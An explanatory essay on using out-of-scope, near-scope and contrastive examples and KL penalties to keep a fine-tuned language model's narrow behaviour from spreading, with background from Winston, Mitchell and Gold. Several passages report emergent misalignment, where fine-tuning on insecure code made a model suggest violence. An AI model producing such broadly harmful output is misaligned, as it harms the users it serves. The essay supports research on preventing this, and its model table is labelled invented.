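# Negative and contrastive examples for specifying the boundary of a narrow behaviour

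## What it means to teach a model where a behaviour stops

Fine-tuning further trains an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to change how it responds in some kind of situation. For example, a company may want its support assistant to decline questions about a rival's products, or a safety researcher may want to study a model that gives bad medical advice. In both cases the change should have a limit, but fine-tuning often alters responses in situations the developer didn't mean to affect. One remedy is to add prompts to the training data on which the model should respond as it did before. It is much less settled how many such prompts a developer needs, which ones help, and whether the model keeps to the limit on prompts unlike those in training.

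*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot: “Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss.” Suppose a developer wants to train this into the model, so that the user need not repeat it, and collects a thousand requests for emails to a boss, each with an emoji-free reply. A model that drops emojis only from emails to a boss fits these examples perfectly, but so does a model that drops them from all emails, or one that never uses them at all. Training scores the model only on these examples, and all three models behave identically on them. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the narrow rule, and the developer has little control over which rule the model learns.

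Adding a birthday message to a friend with emojis rules out "never use emojis", and adding an emoji-filled email to a colleague rules out "never use emojis in emails". Each such addition eliminates some of the broader rules that fit the thousand examples.

An *in-scope example* is a training prompt on which the developer wants the new behaviour, with a response that shows it. An *out-of-scope example* is a prompt on which the developer does not want it, with the ordinary response the model should keep giving. A *near-scope example*, which older work calls a near miss, is an out-of-scope example that resembles an in-scope one. Stephan and colleagues illustrate these terms with the rule that specific Python coding questions should get a code snippet and nothing else. “Write a basic Queue class in Python” is in scope, and “When did the Haitian revolution begin?” is out of scope. “Is Python or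 Julia more popular for NLP?” is near-scope, since it mentions Python but asks for no code. A model that had learned only to react to the word “Python” would handle the Haitian question correctly but get the Julia question wrong.

A *contrastive pair* is two examples that differ mainly in the feature that decides whether the behaviour applies, such as the same email addressed once to a boss and once to a colleague. *Boundary examples* are the out-of-scope and near-scope examples that a developer adds to show where the behaviour stops. They should prevent *overgeneralization*, which is when the trained behaviour appears on prompts where nobody intended it.

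### How the training works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assign a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt and a target response and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the target's tokens more probable. This process reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave the target's tokens little probability and would be zero if it had been certain of each one. Developers often compute the loss on the response alone, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does in a benchmark of fine-tuned models. Training then only makes the response more likely given its prompt, and any effect on other prompts is a by-product. *Data mixing* means adding out-of-scope examples to the training set and training on everything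 with this same loss.

Each item in preference training consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or machine annotator has marked as better. The older method trains a separate reward model on these judgements and then applies reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips both steps and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, measuring both against the original model's probabilities. For the email to the boss, the dispreferred response could be the model's own draft with emojis and the preferred one the same draft without them. This pair shows what should change but not where the change should stop, because both responses answer an in-scope prompt. A thousand such pairs would leave the boundary as unclear as a thousand single replies would.

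Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers a developer has to train when fine-tuning a model. A developer using the method from *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one, and the model adds their product to the frozen matrix. A square matrix 4,096 entries wide holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting that Domingues and colleagues use, the two small matrices together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

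The *reference model* is the model as it was before fine-tuning. It stays fixed during training and defines what "unchanged" means. Stephan and colleagues take the responses in their out-of-scope examples from it, so that those examples do not also teach a different style. A response sampled from the reference model or from the model in training is an *on-policy completion*. A *soft constraint* adds a weighted penalty to the loss for departing from the reference model, though the main loss can outweigh it. Such penalties often use KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over next tokens differs from another. DPO also compares the model in training with the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, but its loss does so only on prompts in the preference data, so it does not directly protect the friend's birthday message.

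Emergent misalignment is a dangerous kind of overgeneralization in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain produces broadly harmful behaviour. In the original case, as Domingues and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Domingues and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both the prompt and the harmful content to lie outside the training domain and excludes changes caused by a mere loss of ability. Researchers have produced the effect even with LoRA adapters of rank one, the smallest possible, so keeping the update small does not guarantee safety. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cautions that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once,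 but a difference in response length explained most of the recovery. Boundary examples carry the same risk, because if the ordinary responses are longer than the in-scope ones, some of the apparent success may come from length rather than scope.

### Three meanings of “negative example”

Papers on this subject use the phrase “negative example” for kinds of training data that have different, even opposite, effects.

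A "negative example" is often an out-of-scope example, as in "SCD + Negatives", the name Stephan and colleagues give one of their comparison methods. The response in such an example is a good one, like the birthday message that keeps its emojis, and training makes it more probable. The example is negative only in that its response lacks the new behaviour.

In preference training, the negative example is the dispreferred response, such as an email to the boss with the smiley left in. The prompt is within the behaviour's scope, and the loss makes this response less likely relative to the preferred one. *The Cringe Loss* (2023), which proposes another loss for such data, describes negative examples as showing what a model should not do, and notes that standard training treats all its data as positive.

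That remark matters most for the remaining use of the phrase, which is bad text labelled as bad, such as insecure code headed “DO NOT USE”. Plain supervised fine-tuning does nothing to make the model less likely to write this text. If the code is part of the target, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write it.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a December preprint, tested whether the label helps anyway. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on several sets of training text, each mixed with clean code. One set presented code with security holes as the correct solution. Another surrounded the same kind of code with warnings, as teaching material on what to avoid. Other sets contained prose about vulnerabilities without any code, passing references to them in fiction and news, or only secure code. Enkhbayar then gave the models ordinary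 requests, such as for database queries or authentication, and counted how often the output contained the vulnerable patterns.

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 16.7%. It rose to 83.3% after direct exposure and 76.7% after exposure with warnings, but the difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant. The rate was 33.3% after training on prose descriptions, 23.3% after passing references and 10% after secure code. Every output of the warning-trained model also reproduced the warning, so the model had apparently learned the warning and the bad code as a single block.

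“Statistically indistinguishable” is a weaker claim than “equal”, and the study is small. Enkhbayar does not report how many training examples or test outputs were used. All six rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 outputs per condition. If that is right, the comparison between direct and warned exposure is 25 outputs against 23, and a test of that size would usually miss a true difference of 20 points. The drop from 16.7% to 10% after training on secure code, which Enkhbayar interprets as modest counter-learning, would likewise be a difference of two outputs. In a later test of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the starting rate is 7%, and the paper does not reconcile this with the 76.7%. The study is also a single-author preprint, limited to code and to models of at most three billion parameters. Despite these doubts, the rise from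 16.7% to 76.7% shows that the warnings did not keep the model from learning the code, though they may have weakened the learning somewhat.

Experiments on factual beliefs point in a similar direction. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents asserting false claims, each with a disclaimer at the top saying that the document was there to instil a falsehood. The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the models readily identified the documents as false when asked. The belief disappeared when the researchers trained a model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend that the claims were true, then tested it without that prompt. A disclaimer at the start of the user's message had no such effect on plausible claims, so the label's position cannot be the whole explanation. According to the paper, the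 instruction to pretend gave the model a role to which the false content could attach.

Labels can also be useful after training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a special marker through unsafe passages and never puts it in safe ones. While the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations likely to produce the marker. The protection comes from this steering, which plain fine-tuning on labelled text does not include.

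### Measuring the boundary

To find out whether a model has learned a limit, an evaluator needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs on in-scope prompts, on out-of-scope prompts of the kinds that appeared in training, and on out-of-scope prompts of kinds that training never included. The evaluator also needs to compare each rate with the reference model's. Many models seldom put emojis in an email to a boss anyway, so an emoji-free email from one of them is no evidence that the training did anything.

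The following models and figures are invented. The reference model uses emojis in every reply of the kinds tested. Its three fine-tuned versions were all trained with recipes and emails to friends as out-of-scope examples. The last column is the share of all test prompts handled correctly, with equal numbers of each kind of prompt.

| Model | Emojis left out: emails to the boss (in scope) | Emojis left out: recipes, emails to friends (out of scope, in training) | Emojis left out: birthday cards, group chats (out of scope, not in training) | Handled correctly overall |
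|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 18% | 18% | 87% |
| B | 62% | 1% | 1% | 87% |
| C | 98% | 2% | 36% | 87% |

Model A has learned the behaviour but leaks a little of it everywhere. Model B hardly leaks, mostly because it has learned the behaviour badly. Model C has learned to leave recipes and emails to friends alone, but not that the rule concerns the boss. Without the column for unseen kinds, C would look by far the best of the three, with 98% of prompts handled correctly. Each model needs a different repair, and the overall score doesn't show which.

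Real results show the same masking. Two of the methods that Stephan and colleagues compare have similar overall scores, 0.587 and 0.578. The first scores 0.677 for following the instruction in scope and 0.503 for unwanted change outside it, while the second scores 0.402 and 0.246. A single out-of-scope rate can also hide differences when the behaviour is as broad as "misalignment". Domingues and colleagues split misalignment into eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and tested eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same general misalignment rate had quite different profiles across the eight behaviours.

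The choice of unseen kinds can decide whether a model passes the test. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful datasets and scored their answers to 822 unrelated chat prompts for "evilness". The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the model layer with the best fit. Even a weaker relationship would matter for testing, because a model may pass with no boundary examples at all if the unseen kinds are all far from the in-scope examples. The test therefore needs some unseen kinds that are close to them,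 such as a message to a former boss or an email to a client for the emoji rule.

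## How boundary examples and soft constraints enter the training objective

The developer of the emoji rule wants low loss on emails to the boss and little change everywhere else. A constrained optimization problem expresses both wishes:

minimise T subject to D ≤ ε

T is the average cross-entropy loss on the in-scope examples, D is the average change in the model's behaviour over all out-of-scope prompts, and ε is the largest change the developer will accept. To measure the change on one prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability that the model in training gives it. The KL divergence from p to q is

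KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly on that prompt and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

### From a limit to a weight

Gradient descent minimises a single number, so the developer has to fold the limit into the loss. The standard way is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, and to look for the model that minimises the largest value the following expression can take as λ varies:

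T + λ(D − ε)

If D is above the limit, the expression grows without bound as λ increases, so no such model can be the minimum. If D is below the limit, the expression is largest at λ = 0, where only T remains. The solution is therefore the model with the lowest in-scope loss among those that keep D within the limit.

If the developer instead fixes λ before training, the term −λε is a constant that doesn't affect which model is best. Dropping it removes the limit ε and leaves the soft constraint T + λD. With a weight of 0.5, one nat of out-of-scope change adds as much to the objective as half a nat of in-scope loss, but the developer can't tell from the weight how much out-of-scope change the finished model will show.

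The alternative is to keep ε and adjust the weight during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the basic rule, in which η is a step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(D − ε))

The weight rises while the change exceeds the limit and falls when the change is below it. A fixed weight is the special case where the step size η is 0. Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted weights on a small classification task that required an average probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. Theirs is a position paper with experiments far removed from language models, but fine-tuning shows a similar sensitivity to the weight. *The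 Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with mixed-in general data. A weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but mildly reduced learning, while a weight of 0.001 cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing learning.

Some limits can't be reached with any fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some ε between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1, the weighted sum is smallest at π/2, where the constraint fails completely. With a weight above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint far more than necessary. No weight gives the correct solution, which lies in between. Neural network losses are also non-convex, so this can happen in fine-tuning, though the example doesn't show how often it does. Adjusting the weight during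 training doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the plain update rule fails to converge on this example and needs damping.

The extra computation is small. Ramirez and colleagues measured overheads of 5.2% and 1.6% in two settings. For language models, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes an adjusted-weight scheme that takes about as much computation as an ordinary penalty, although the paper's own, slower method produced less harmful output on two of three tasks.

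Adjusting the penalty weight λ selects a point on the trade-off between learning a behaviour and limiting its spread, but it can't improve the trade-off itself. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning updated all layers, the strength of a trained persona inside its domain predicted its strength outside it. Regularization and other settings changed both strengths together, but updating only the last three layers could break the relationship. If a developer's penalty behaves like the regularization in that study, tuning λ will not produce a narrow behaviour.

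A limit on the average change can hide large changes on a few prompts. If 990 of 1,000 out-of-scope prompts show no change and ten birthday messages each change by one nat, D is only 0.01. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore gives each training example its own limit and its own multiplier, so that the weight grows only on examples that exceed their limit. Since a few odd examples could then block all learning, the method can also loosen individual limits in exchange for a penalty. It reduced the worst violations on three tasks with small language models while largely preserving performance.

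### Five training objectives

In practice the developer has n in-scope examples and m out-of-scope ones, and D becomes an average over the m out-of-scope prompts. Let B be the average cross-entropy on the out-of-scope examples.

| Method | What training minimises | Needed for the out-of-scope side |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | (nT + mB) / (n + m) | Prompts with responses |
| Up-weighted mixing | T + λB | Prompts with responses |
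| KL penalty | T + λD | Prompts, and the reference model's output probabilities |
| Hidden-state penalty | T + λH | Prompts, and the reference model's internal activations |
| Gradient projection | T, with each update corrected | Prompts with responses |

Data mixing already gives the boundary examples a weight. Dividing its formula by n/(n + m) gives T + (m/n)B, so mixing a thousand emoji-free emails with 250 ordinary replies amounts to λ = 0.25. Up-weighting lets the developer change λ without collecting more data. The C3PO loss of Stephan and colleagues adds weighted terms of the same kind to DPO. The mixing and up-weighting formulas both average over examples. If the software averages over tokens instead, longer responses count for more, so the true weight also depends on response length. Mixing is the only one of the five methods available to a customer who can only upload a data file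 to a provider's fine-tuning service.

At each position in a response, the KL penalty takes both models' probabilities for every possible next token and sums the differences by the formula above. This requires response text, which the reference model can write, so the developer has to supply only prompts. With LoRA, the developer doesn't need to keep a separate copy of the reference model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) obtains the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off and running the text through the model once more. The two models are identical when training begins, so the penalty and its gradient start at zero and grow only as the trained model drifts from the reference.

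A hidden-state penalty, H, is the average of ‖h − h₀‖², the squared distance between the activations of the model in training and those of the reference model on the same text. Kaczér and colleagues tested a version called LDIFS, which compares activations at every fifth layer, and found that it had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. This kind of penalty may block harmless changes, because two models can have different activations and still write the same text, while a small shift that it barely penalises may be enough to alter a response.

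Gradient projection changes the update and leaves the loss alone. Let g be the gradient of T and b the gradient of B. Training moves the weights a small step against g, which raises B whenever g·b is negative. The method removes the part of g that lies along b:

g′ = g − (g·b / ‖b‖²) b

If g is (2, −1) and b is (0, 1), then g′ is (2, 0) and g′·b = 0, so a small step leaves B unchanged to a first approximation. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this correction only when g·b is negative, because otherwise the in-scope step doesn't raise the out-of-scope loss. It then adds a weighted multiple of b to the update, so the method still has a weight to tune. Small errors can still accumulate over thousands of steps, and each step requires a second gradient. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that this often takes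 two to three times as much compute as ordinary training, though that paper is promoting an alternative that takes less.

### When data mixing is a soft constraint

Mixing and the KL penalty look like different tools, one made of data and the other of mathematics. They are closely related if the out-of-scope responses come from the reference model. Averaged over such responses, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) gives

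−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the reference model, which measures how varied its responses are. The second is KL(p‖q). Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use the same step in *Retaining by Doing* to show that supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence to whatever source its target responses come from.

Suppose the next character in a birthday message to a friend is either an emoji or a full stop. The reference model gives the emoji a probability of 0.9 and the full stop 0.1. After some training on emails to the boss, the model gives each a probability of 0.5.

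- Entropy of the reference model: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats
- KL divergence: 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats
- Cross-entropy: −0.9 ln 0.5 − 0.1 ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats

The first two values add up to the third. The reference model stays fixed, so training can't change the 0.325 and can lower the cross-entropy only by shrinking the 0.368. Mixing in completions from the reference model is therefore a soft constraint that the developer estimates from samples, with weight m/n. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) extends the equivalence to whole responses. *InstructReplay* (2026) concludes that a developer who has stored the reference model's responses doesn't need to run that model during training.

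The equivalence holds on average, but a small sample can depart from it. Ten sampled continuations of the birthday message would all contain the emoji about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a model that fitted those ten perfectly would never choose the full stop. The KL penalty uses the probabilities of both the emoji and the full stop every time. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and cross-entropy led to only slightly more.

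The sampling method also affects the target. If the reference model always picks its most likely token, every response contains the emoji and the target becomes (1, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.1). Discarding responses that look poor also shifts the target. Fresh, unfiltered samples from the model in training cannot replace the reference model's samples in this loss. The average gradient of a model's cross-entropy on its own samples is zero, so training on them would not, on average, move the model back towards the old behaviour.

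Training on responses from another source, such as human writers or a different model, pulls the model towards that source's behaviour instead of the reference model's. Suppose the ordinary replies come from an assistant that uses the emoji half the time. The cross-entropy is then 0.693 for the drifted model and 1.204 for one that still matches the reference model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the out-of-scope examples would train the old behaviour away, even though each one is a good reply. A KL penalty on the same text avoids this problem because the reference model still supplies the probabilities to match, and the responses only determine the contexts in which the two models are compared. This is one reason mixing and a KL penalty can produce different results from the same examples. With the prompts held fixed, *InstructReplay* found that the model's own answers preserved general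 performance better on average than the dataset's answers.

The identity also shows how out-of-scope examples differ from training that pushes a model away from bad outputs. The out-of-scope loss in the birthday case has a floor of 0.325, which the model reaches when it matches the reference model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that a loss which only lowers the probability of selected outputs has no floor and specifies no target. For example, penalising emoji-free birthday messages this way would not specify what the model should write instead.

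### Where the developer computes the penalty

The formula T + λD doesn't specify which prompts go into D, and a penalty on in-scope prompts opposes the behaviour that T is meant to teach. Suppose the reference model would use an emoji in an email to the boss with probability 0.9, but none of the training examples contain one. If the penalty applies to this same email and λ = 1, the best achievable model still uses an emoji 45% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it uses one about 8% of the time. More training won't reduce either number, because T and D are minimised at different emoji probabilities for the same email.

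Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, with a weight of 0.1, and tested it on an artificial algebra task in which the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. On the three tiers with swapped signs, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 30% to 38% of questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, it stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On the tier with the usual meanings, where the reference model already tended towards correct answers, the penalised model did better than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

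Yet the same penalty did not hurt performance on questions about Faroese texts, where scores rose from zero to 44.55% with the penalty and 41.60% without it. Both tasks were new to the model, but the difference may be that the reference model gave a high probability to the wrong answer in the algebra task and to no particular answer in the Faroese one. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would impede real tasks.

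A penalty on in-scope text can also fail to preserve behaviour outside that scope. *InstructReplay* trained models on new facts and tested the same KL penalty on different kinds of text. The penalty barely helped when applied to answers from the training domain. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, still fell by 43 points, and responses shrank to a fifth of their original length. Applying the penalty to text the model had generated without the usual chat formatting recovered about two thirds of the lost score, and applying it to the model's own answers to general instructions recovered almost all of it. The models learned about the same amount in every case, so the in-scope penalty did not hinder learning here.

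Chen and colleagues reported a compatible result in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty during training on one task made little difference to how much the model forgot of other tasks, except in one combination of model family and task. Training on responses from the initial model wasn't sufficient by itself either, since fine-tuning on only its correct answers to prompts from the target task still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

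The remedy is to apply the task loss and the penalty to separate sets of prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) computes its KL penalty on about 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset that shows neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait, and averages it over a separate batch at each step. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) labels each prompt 1 or 0, then applies only the task loss to prompts labelled 1 and only the penalty to those labelled 0.

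In principle, this separation removes the conflict. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much a safety penalty can reduce task performance, and the bound sums only over prompts that occur in both the task data and the safety data. If the two datasets share no prompts, the penalty does not reduce task performance under the paper's assumptions. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on an email to a colleague can interfere with the model's behaviour on an email to the boss, even though the prompts differ.

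*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a mathematical model with no prompts, only an old and a new kind of output. Training on new outputs alone drives the share of old outputs to zero. If a fraction of the training data is old, the model ends up producing old outputs in that same fraction. A language model that hadn't learned to notice the recipient would be in the same position. After training on 800 emoji-free emails to the boss and 200 emoji-filled emails to colleagues, its best guess would be to use emojis in 20% of emails to either. Adding more colleague emails would then make the no-emoji rule spread less to colleagues, but the model would also follow it less reliably with the boss. To avoid that trade-off, the model has to learn the feature that separates the two cases. Helping it learn that feature is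 a stronger reason to include near-scope examples than increasing their share of the data.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(p‖q), which most papers call the forward direction in this setting, weights each difference by the reference model's probabilities. It is large when the trained model has stopped doing something that the reference model often did. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), weights each difference by the trained model's probabilities and is large when the trained model does something new. In the birthday example, KL(p‖q) is 0.368 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.511 nats.

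The gap between the forward and reverse divergences can be wider for leaks. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some question with probability 0.001, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises that to 0.05. The forward divergence is only 0.046 nats, because nearly all of the reference model's usual answers remain almost as likely as before. The reverse divergence is 0.148 nats. A soft constraint in the forward direction, and therefore data mixing too, penalises a rare new behaviour comparatively lightly. However, the developer can estimate the forward divergence from responses sampled once from the reference model before training, whereas estimating the reverse divergence over whole responses normally requires new samples as the model changes.

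The names "forward" and "reverse" KL are not reliable, so a reader has to check the formula. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calls KL(q‖p) forward because its samples come from the model being trained.

Chen and colleagues also studied the two directions, but as ways of learning the new task. Their simulations used bell curves in place of a language model, and the result depended on the starting point. When the model was a single curve, learning in the forward direction lost slightly less of the old behaviour than learning in the reverse direction (overlap fell by 0.64, against 0.70). When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, forward learning reduced overlap by 0.12, while reverse learning left the old curve largely intact. These simulations included no penalty on out-of-scope prompts, so they don't settle which direction makes the better penalty.

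### The limit applies only to the prompts supplied

The ideal D is an average over every out-of-scope prompt that a user might send. All five methods replace those prompts with a few hundred or a few thousand that the developer chose. Even an infinite weight would guarantee only that the model stays the same on the chosen prompts. Model C in the invented table above leaked mainly on kinds of prompt missing from its training, so its out-of-scope loss on recipes and emails to friends would be almost as low as that of a model that had learned the rule correctly.

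A KL penalty gets more information from each prompt than a sampled response does, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but that information covers only that prompt. Gradient projection protects only the loss on the current batch of examples. An adjusted weight can be misleading, because it starts to drop once the change on the supplied prompts falls below ε, regardless of how much behaviour changes on other prompts, such as those about birthday cards. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, and add that a fixed penalty is no safer.

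Protection can still spread to prompts the developer left out, because the weights that produce a friendly email also help produce a birthday card, and preserving the behaviour on one may preserve it on the other. How far it spreads depends on the network and the choice of examples, and the objective does not control it. Even the method of Hounie and colleagues, the strictest described here, has one multiplier for each training example and none for omitted prompts.

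## Near misses and minimal pairs before large language models

No training objective protects a model's behaviour on prompts the developer leaves out, so the outcome of training depends heavily on which out-of-scope examples the developer includes. Researchers have studied how to choose such examples since about 1970, at first with programs simple enough that anyone could trace what a single example changed.

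### Winston's arch

*Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), a doctoral thesis at MIT, describes one of the first such programs. The program learned concepts like "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. It first turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as which block supports which and which blocks touch.

Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the program learns what an arch is. In the first of four scenes, two upright bricks support a third, and the teacher calls this an arch. The program stores the whole description without marking which parts matter. In the second scene the uprights touch, and the teacher says it is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds the extra contact relation, and marks contact between the uprights as forbidden. The third scene lacks the support relations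 and is not an arch either, so the program marks support as required.

The fourth scene has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it as an arch, so the program has to loosen its description. It searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", and redefines an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that don't touch. A pyramid on top would have forced it to use the much wider class "object".

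Winston summed up the pattern in a 2010 lecture: "The examples always generalize, and the near misses always specialize." A near miss is informative because it differs from the current description in only one respect. If the top block in the second scene had also had a new shape, the program could not have determined whether the contact or the shape disqualified the scene.

The program therefore relied on its teacher, who, according to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, had to know how the program represented scenes internally and had to label the near misses. That paper's system, ALIGN, finds its own near misses by searching for similar cases with a different label. It did better than a version without near misses on hand-drawn sketches and on concepts from strategy-game maps.

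A near miss can teach a program only about features included in the program's description of the example. Winston's networks leave out how tall a block is, so no example could have taught his program that an arch must be tall. The problem is harder for developers of language models because they can't easily see which difference between two examples the model will learn from. An email to a colleague may differ from an email to the boss by only one name in the text, but the model may also represent it as less formal.

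Current work on written rules still uses the idea of changing one thing at a time. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, discuss a policy of showing empathy to upset customers before offering a solution, which fails when a customer only wants to know the refund amount. They recommend pairing such a failure with a success so that a single variable, here the kind of help the customer needs, explains the different outcome. If a pair differs in several relevant variables, they would split it into several pairs.

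### Version spaces

Winston's program kept one description and revised it. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that instead keeps the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far, called the version space. Mitchell applied the method to a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

The set can be enormous, so the method stores only the most specific surviving rules, called S, and the most general ones, called G. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* states that a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it lies between these two boundaries. The method widens S as little as possible when S fails to cover an in-scope example, and narrows G as little as possible when G covers an out-of-scope one. When S and G meet, only one rule is left.

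Suppose a message has three features: its language (English or French), its type (email or card) and its recipient (boss or colleague). For each feature, a candidate rule for leaving out emojis may either require a particular value or ignore the feature.

| Example added | Label | Rules left | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English email to the boss | In scope | 8 | English emails to the boss | All messages |
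| French email to the boss | In scope | 4 | Emails to the boss | All messages |
| English email to a colleague | Out of scope | 2 | Emails to the boss | All messages to the boss |
| English card to the boss | Out of scope | 1 | Emails to the boss | Emails to the boss |

The two out-of-scope examples are near misses, since each lacks one required feature. A card to a colleague lacks both. If it had been the example in the third row, it would have removed only the rule "all messages", leaving three rules instead of two. More cards to colleagues would have removed no further rules, and more emails to the boss wouldn't help either, since all the remaining rules already cover them.

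The method can permanently discard the correct rule after one labelling error. If someone mistakenly labels an email to a colleague as in scope, S widens to "all emails" and the correct rule is lost. A later, correctly labelled email to a colleague would then leave no rule that fits all the examples.

### What in-scope examples alone can teach

E. Mark Gold proved a limit on learning without out-of-scope examples in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner receives an endless list that contains every correct sentence of an unknown language and no incorrect ones. It guesses a grammar after each sentence, and it succeeds if, after finitely many guesses, it reaches a correct grammar and never changes it.

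Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify every language in the class from correct sentences alone. To see why, suppose the emoji rule is either "no emojis to the people on this list", for some finite list, or "no emojis to anyone", and the number of possible recipients is unlimited. A learner that always guesses the people seen so far will keep changing its guess forever if the true rule is "anyone". A learner that eventually settles on "anyone" may be wrong, because the true rule may cover only the people seen so far, and no further in-scope example will ever contradict the guess. Gold also showed that a learner that receives labelled incorrect sentences as well can identify far richer classes, including the class of all context-free languages. It can go through the possible grammars in a fixed order and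 keep the first one that fits the examples so far.

The result depends on strict conditions. The learner must find the exact rule for every language in the class, whatever order the examples come in, and can't rely on how often sentences occur. The result also depends heavily on the class, and Dana Angluin worked out in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980) which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. For example, if the class consists of intervals of whole numbers between fixed limits, a learner that always guesses the narrowest interval around the examples will eventually be right, without seeing anything outside the correct interval. Out-of-scope examples become necessary when no narrowest rule fits the data or when the learner doesn't prefer the narrowest one. The ordinary fine-tuning loss doesn't favour the narrowest rule, and in emergent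 misalignment the learned behaviour was much wider than the data required.

Language models learn grammar from text that consists almost entirely of positive examples. They can use frequency, which Gold's learner can't. Raising the probability of one continuation lowers that of the others, so a word order that never occurs becomes improbable. However, this indirect evidence only applies to possible responses to the same prompt, so emoji-free emails to the boss give no evidence about whether birthday cards should contain emoji.

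### How many examples a teacher needs

In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns formalise how many labelled examples are needed to single out one rule from a class. For each rule, they take the smallest set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the largest of these sets.

For example, suppose a model should leave out emojis in messages sent from hour 9 to hour 17, and the only candidate rules are unbroken runs of hours between 0 and 23. Four examples are enough to identify the rule: in-scope ones at 9 and 17, and out-of-scope ones at 8 and 18. The first two show that the run includes every hour from 9 to 17, and the other two rule out a longer run. Without the example at 18, seven runs remain possible, ending at any hour from 17 to 23. No number of extra out-of-scope examples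 from the early morning would rule out any of the seven.

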